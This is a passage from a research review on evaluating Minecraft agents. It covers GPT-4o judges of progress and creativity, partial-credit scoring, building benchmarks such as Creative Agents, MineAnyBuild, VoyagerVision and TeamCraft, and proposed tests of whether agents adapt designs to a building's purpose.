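MineCLIP did much worse here than on Fan and colleagues' curated attempts, probably because the tasks were more varied and it had to rank two attempts instead of separating clear successes from clear failures. GPT-4o was better at comparing buildings than crafting attempts, perhaps because a building stays in view while a choice in a crafting menu can fall between two sampled frames. A program could judge crafting attempts exactly.

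The paper's main agreement figure, 91.5%, is GPT-4o's average F1 score across the six qualities. For progress alone, the F1 score is 84.0. Both figures exclude ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad, which probably include many of the hardest comparisons. In BASALT, nearly half of the comparisons between houses were draws.

The researchers also collected 227 human ratings of single videos. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings for progress and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 between human raters. GPT-4o's scores therefore matched human ratings almost as closely as those ratings matched each other, and much of the remaining disagreement about creativity may arise because creativity is vaguely defined.

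Agents in these tests were not trained on GPT-4o's scores, so they could not have learned its mistakes. But Zheng and colleagues provide a way to use the scores as a training reward. An agent trained this way would raise the same doubt as the agents trained and judged with MineCLIP, even if GPT-4o's scores still agreed with human judgments of other agents.

### Partial progress on creative, combined and harder tasks

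MCU's progress score gives partial credit. In one example, an agent stacked two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin, but no golem appeared. GPT-4o rated the progress as partial, whereas a program that checked for a golem would have returned 0. An agent can therefore have a progress score of 40% without ever completing the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on 30 single tasks, including five building tasks, and on five combined tasks, such as tilling soil and planting seeds. The averages below are calculated from the individual task scores because some of the paper's averages don't match them.

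| Agent | All 30 single tasks | The 5 building tasks | The 5 combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 51% | 37% | 38% |
| STEVE-1 | 44% | 22% | 32% |
| VPT | 38% | 11% | 19% |
| VPT with reward training for diamonds | 33% | 18% | 34% |

VPT receives no instruction, yet it averaged 38% progress on the single tasks. It could earn credit by wandering or by using the supplies and creatures placed nearby. GROOT averaged 51%, only 13 points higher, so it could have earned most of its score without responding to the goal. On the building tasks, GROOT led VPT by 26 points, perhaps because an agent seldom builds the requested structure by accident.

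The version of VPT trained with rewards did about as well on combined tasks as on single ones, mostly because one combined task was to make a crafting table from scratch. It made 90% progress on that task, having already practised making crafting tables as a step towards getting diamonds. It made no progress on dyeing and shearing a sheep or on planting seeds.

Harder versions of a task keep the goal but add distractions or worse conditions. GROOT's average progress on six tasks fell from 50% to 36% in the harder versions. Its progress on sleeping in a bed fell from 85% to 50% when the bed was inside a house instead of directly in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the house, GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest or walked outside. Its progress on mining iron ore rose from 56% to 60%, but with ten attempts at each version, this difference could easily be due to chance.

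On a standard set of 80 single and 20 combined tasks, STEVE-1, which receives instructions, made only slightly more progress than VPT, which does not. STEVE-1 averaged 31.4% progress in the easier versions and VPT averaged 29.1%. In the harder versions, they averaged 23.1% and 23.0%.

Zheng and colleagues also reported that STEVE-1's average progress was 38.4% on programmatic tasks and 22.6% on creative ones. This comparison is more useful than MineDojo's because the same judge scored both kinds of task. A missing training reward can't explain the gap, since STEVE-1 learned from recorded play. A missing recipe probably explains little of it, because MCU supplies the materials and STEVE-1 has no planner that would use a recipe.

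STEVE-1 may also score lower on creative tasks because the instructions are vague, the activities are rare in the recordings, or the buildings require precise control. GPT-4o may also write stricter criteria for these tasks. Partial credit could add to the gap, because an agent that ignored its instructions would probably earn more by accident on programmatic tasks. VPT's scores on the two groups would help measure this effect, but Zheng and colleagues report them separately only for STEVE-1.

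## Building structures from a description

Like a human player, an agent given only a sentence asking for a sandstone palace has to imagine one, decide where each block goes, collect the blocks, place them and check the result. It can fail at any of these steps. It may imagine a plain box, plan a wall one block out of line, run out of sandstone, dig through a finished wall to reach the next one, or accept a badly damaged building as complete. Most tests of building leave some of these steps to the researchers or to ordinary software, so two agents that both build from a description may have done quite different parts of the work.

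### Imagining the design

In December 2023, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Agents*, split the agent into an imaginator and a controller. Given an instruction $l$, the imaginator $I$ produces a detailed design $g$, and the controller $\pi$ then chooses each action $a$ from the state of the game $s$, the design and the instruction:

$$P(a \mid s,l)=\sum_g I(g \mid l)\,\pi(a \mid s,g,l).$$

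The sum covers every design the agent might imagine, but in each attempt the agent imagines and builds only one. Many different structures would satisfy an instruction such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice", and the imaginator produces a single design that gives the controller a definite goal.

Zhang and colleagues tried two imaginators. The first, GPT-4, answered five questions about the building's appearance, materials, size, parts and special features. The second, the image generator Stable Diffusion, drew the finished building after they fine-tuned it on about 14,000 captioned pictures of Minecraft buildings.

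GPT-4 produced considerably better buildings when it wrote a plan before the code. They scored higher for correctness, complexity, visual quality and functionality than the buildings it coded without a plan. Because GPT-4 wrote the plan itself, the plan gave it no new knowledge, so the gain probably came from settling the details before writing any code.

A picture shows only the outside of a building, and agents that worked from pictures sometimes built solid houses with no room inside. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak three-dimensional understanding of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. Their instructions may also have contributed, because the sample program they gave the model fills a 5×5×5-block cube with planks and then reports the house as built.

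### Turning the design into block positions

The *Creative Agents* project also had two kinds of controller, one of which used a pair of trained networks. The first network converted the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 by 32 cells, with a colour for each cell and the probability that it contained a block. The second, trained on recorded building steps, chose which cell to fill next or decided to stop. The conversion often lost the building's structure and left some blocks floating where the agent could not place them. It also identified materials only by colour, so the agent used whichever block looked most similar.

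The other controller used GPT-4 or GPT-4V to write a program that placed blocks through Mineflayer. The programs ran more reliably, but the buildings were simple and square, because the easiest code for a wall is a loop that fills a rectangle.

*MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin et al., 2025) isolates this step with about 4,000 tasks. In three of the five task types, a model writes a blueprint, a three-dimensional table with a block type in each cell, and Mineflayer builds it automatically. The other two types are questions about images. Scores below are out of 10 unless given as percentages.

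| Task type | What the model does | GPT-4o | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Designs a structure from a description with some explanation | 3.27 | 3.53 |
| Spatial understanding | Turns a list of block positions into a blueprint | 4.75 | 5.07 |
| Creativity | Designs a structure as inventively as it can | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Spatial reasoning | Recognizes a block shape after rotation | 24.4% | 26.7% |
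| Spatial commonsense | Judges, for example, whether a refrigerator belongs in a bathroom | 7.32 | 7.52 |

GPT-4.1 scored the plans, the creative designs and the commonsense answers. A blueprint that Mineflayer could not build scored zero.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 41.02 out of 100, which is the unweighted average of its five results. It led because of its scores on the questions; Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the three building tasks, averaging 3.9 out of 10 to GPT-4o's 3.6. All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can build.

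The spatial understanding task is the most useful for locating the failure because it requires no design. The instructions give the position of every block, layer by layer, and the model only has to copy them into the table. The best model still earned about half the marks. The rotation results are worse than they look because some questions offer four options and others only two, so a model that guessed would average at least 25%.

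On average, 93% of the blueprints from leading commercial models ran, so the models' low scores mostly reflect structures that were buildable but poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, overlapped the five Olympic rings instead of laying them flat. Wei and colleagues found that models often described an original design in words but couldn't convert it into positions, so a dull building is weak evidence that the model had a dull idea. They also found that models built boxes when a task called for an irregular shape.

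The models may have seen many of the structures in training, because Wei and colleagues took them from public sites such as GrabCraft, which publishes Minecraft designs. If so, it doesn't seem to have helped the models much.

### Materials and the order of placement

*Creative Agents* ran in survival mode, where players normally have to collect everything they use, but Zhang and colleagues supplied the blocks and instructed GPT-4V never to check whether it had enough. Their agents therefore didn't have to mine any blocks, though they could still fail to place them.

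Placing the blocks also takes some planning. A player has to attach each block to something already there, so a roof needs walls or temporary scaffolding beneath it. The player also needs a route to each position. When Mineflayer's path planner found none, it dug through whatever was in the way, and many of the finished buildings had holes in their walls.

Order matters even more when several agents build together, because one may have to wait for another to place a block. In *CausalMACE*, Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model split a task into subtasks and list the dependencies between them. To test whether each dependency came from the game rules they had supplied or from the model's recalled knowledge, they replaced one rule at a time with its opposite, such as a rule that players can place blocks they do not have, and prompted the model again.

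Let $Y$ be 1 if the model says that one subtask depends on another and 0 if it doesn't. With a set $R$ of $k$ rules, and $R_i^*$ for the same set with rule $i$ reversed, the average effect of the rules is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[Y(R)-Y(R_i^*)\big].$$

If the result is zero, no single reversal changed the model's answer, and the system deletes the dependency. This is similar to changing a recipe to see whether an agent responds. However, the test would delete a correct dependency if the model had learned it so well that altering the rule didn't change its answer, or if the dependency followed from each of two rules independently.

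Teams of two, three and six agents using this method completed 57%, 65% and 76% of their construction tasks, with partial credit for unfinished structures. VillagerAgent, an earlier system, completed 36% with two agents and 52% with three. Agents in both systems received a blueprint, so the results measure how well they organized the building work, not how well they designed structures.

### Checking the finished structure

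Voyager's critic received only text, so it could not check whether a wall was straight. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, therefore gave the agent screenshots and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can process images. They had the agent attempt each of five structures five times in flat worlds and five times in ordinary ones, and they checked the critic's judgments by hand.

| Structure | Description in the prompt | Flat worlds | Ordinary worlds | Critic's total | True total |
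|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Three planks high | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall | Four blocks high and four long | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Stairs | Adjacent pillars three, two and one block high | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Nether portal | Obsidian frame of a stated size, lit with flint and steel | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Pyramid | Three centred platforms of stated sizes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 | 2 of 10 |

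The critic reported 20 successes, but the agent had only 18. The error is small overall, but both false successes were pyramids, so two of the four pyramids the critic accepted were wrong. The critic saw each structure from the agent's viewpoint, which Smyth and Suglia say was sometimes badly chosen, and a single view can hide the far side of a pyramid. It had better guidance for the pole, because its instructions included two worked examples of judging one. False successes can also spread mistakes to later tasks through the skill library.

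The agent built stairs three times as often as it built a wall, although a wall seems simpler. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the prompt explains the difference, because it described the stairs as a row of pillars but didn't break the wall down in a similar way. The agent could usually build a pole, and a wall is four poles side by side. If the explanation is right, the agent could follow this kind of breakdown but often failed to work one out itself. The wall also takes 16 blocks and the stairs only six, so the longer task may account for some of the gap.

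The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts in flat worlds and six of 25 in ordinary ones, where it often failed to find level ground. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, the agent chose its own structures and gathered its own materials. This time it succeeded more often in ordinary worlds (45%) than in flat ones (33%). It completed an average of 2.75 different structures per 50-round run, most of them about as simple as the five in the table.

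In *Creative Agents*, the judges assessed appearance as well as shape. GPT-4V and 49 people, who answered questionnaires, compared buildings in pairs and scored each one out of ten. Four agents each followed 20 instructions, which gave 120 pairs. GPT-4V chose the same building as most of the people in 62.5% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When Zhang and colleagues compared the scores instead, agreement was 67% for the overall score and ranged from 52% to 71% for the four separate qualities.

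People and GPT-4V both gave first place to the agent that combined a picture with GPT-4V's code, so GPT-4V was probably not just favouring its own work. But people ranked the agent with the trained networks last, while GPT-4V ranked the agent that had no plan last. With agreement this low, GPT-4V may still be able to identify the best of four agents across 20 instructions, but its judgement of a single building is not reliable. Zheng and colleagues later tested a GPT-4o judge with written criteria, and it agreed with people much more closely.

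### New shapes, new scenes and larger teams

In *TeamCraft*, unlike in these projects, Long, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept particular structures out of the agents' training. They generated 55,000 variants of four kinds of team task (building, clearing blocks, farming and smelting) and trained vision-language models on a demonstration of each variant. For building, the team receives pictures of the finished structure from the top, left and front, and each agent carries some of the blocks. Mineflayer handles walking and placing blocks.

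The researchers held out three kinds of variation:

- New goals. For building, these were eight arrangements of 5 to 12 blocks and three materials that the model had cleared in training but never built with. Other tasks had a new crop, new items to smelt and new shapes to clear.
- New scenes, meaning surroundings that did not appear in training.
- Teams of four, when every team in training had two or three agents.

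The models did about as well in new scenes as in familiar ones. Their success fell much more with new goals and with teams of four.

The errors look like those of a memorized routine. When a tester asked for beetroot, a crop absent from training, a model told an agent to sow beef, which had appeared in the smelting tasks. In teams of four, the models often instructed two or three agents and ignored the last one. This can make building tasks impossible, because each agent carries blocks that the others lack. A planner that worked backwards from the picture would check which agent had each block, and so would include the fourth.

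Vision caused some of the trouble. A language model given the same tasks as lists of coordinates did far better than the models that worked from images. But with more training data, it succeeded less often on new goals and with larger teams. Long and colleagues suggest that it had come to rely on patterns specific to the training examples.

GPT-4o had no training on these tasks, only the rules and one worked example of a similar task, and it failed almost all of them. Its main weakness was reading positions from pictures. In one case it placed a brick at (7, 0, 9) instead of (8, 0, 8). An error that size spoils a structure even if the agent knows exactly what to build.

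### Fifty agents and a thriving civilization

Some instructions include no criterion for completion. In an autumn 2026 trial, researchers from Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilization. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, the agents apparently ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious early projects. Four agents later spent 11 minutes choosing a single agent to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

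This is an anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the vague goal or the size of the group did more harm. Coordination alone can lower performance. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks* (2025), which introduced the Mindcraft platform that the trial drew on, reports a drop of up to 15% when agents had to communicate in detail. The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon also had to divide up their work, but they could always work out what they still had to do to kill it, whereas a planner can't work backward from "thriving" because it has no clear end point.

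### What a new building can show about planning

A building can count as evidence of means-end reasoning only for the steps that the agent carried out itself.

| Test | Design | Block positions | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creative Agents* | Agent | Agent | Supplied |
| VoyagerVision, five structures | Mostly in the prompt | Agent | Apparently supplied |
| VoyagerVision, its own choice of structure | Agent | Agent | Agent |
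| MineAnyBuild, designing tasks | Agent | Agent | Not needed |
| TeamCraft, building tasks | Supplied as pictures | Agent | Supplied |

Only VoyagerVision's second experiment left all three to the agent. Even there, Smyth and Suglia told it to collect 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before every build, so it didn't have to discover that subgoal.

An ordinary house is weak evidence of generalization, however good it looks. Language models are trained on many descriptions of houses, so a builder can reproduce the familiar four walls, door and roof without working out what each part is for. Zhang and colleagues' more unusual requests, such as a fortress with a drawbridge or an underwater observatory, could have been a stronger test. But the judges saw only pictures and assessed function by looking for rooms and entrances, so a drawbridge that could never open would not have lowered the agent's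 score.

Structures that have to work, such as the lamp circuits in SciCrafter, are more revealing. VoyagerVision's Nether portal also had to work, because an incorrect frame will not light. However, every portal follows the same pattern and the prompt gave the measurements, so the task mainly tested whether the agent could carry out a given design.

An unusual requirement would force the agent to depart from the standard design. The haunted house with a zombie inside could provide one, because zombies burn in sunlight, even under glass. A tester could supply plenty of glass and just enough planks to cover the roof. An agent that worked backwards from the need to keep the zombie alive would save the planks for the roof and build the walls from glass. An agent that followed its usual routine would probably use the planks on the walls first and have too few left for the roof. A program could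 check whether the zombie was still there after noon the next day.

The agent might have read that zombies burn in sunlight, so the tester should also ask for the same house with a chicken inside. Chickens don't burn in sunlight, so the planks could go anywhere. If the agent reserved the planks for the roof only when the house was for a zombie, it would be adapting its design to the building's purpose. This is close to the devaluation test for rats, since the goal changes while the materials stay the same.

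Such a house should be small, because failure on a large one would be hard to interpret. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave 45 Minecraft tasks to programs that only search for plans, which could not cope with worlds containing thousands of objects. A palace can have that many blocks, so an agent may fail to build one even if it plans well on a smaller scale.
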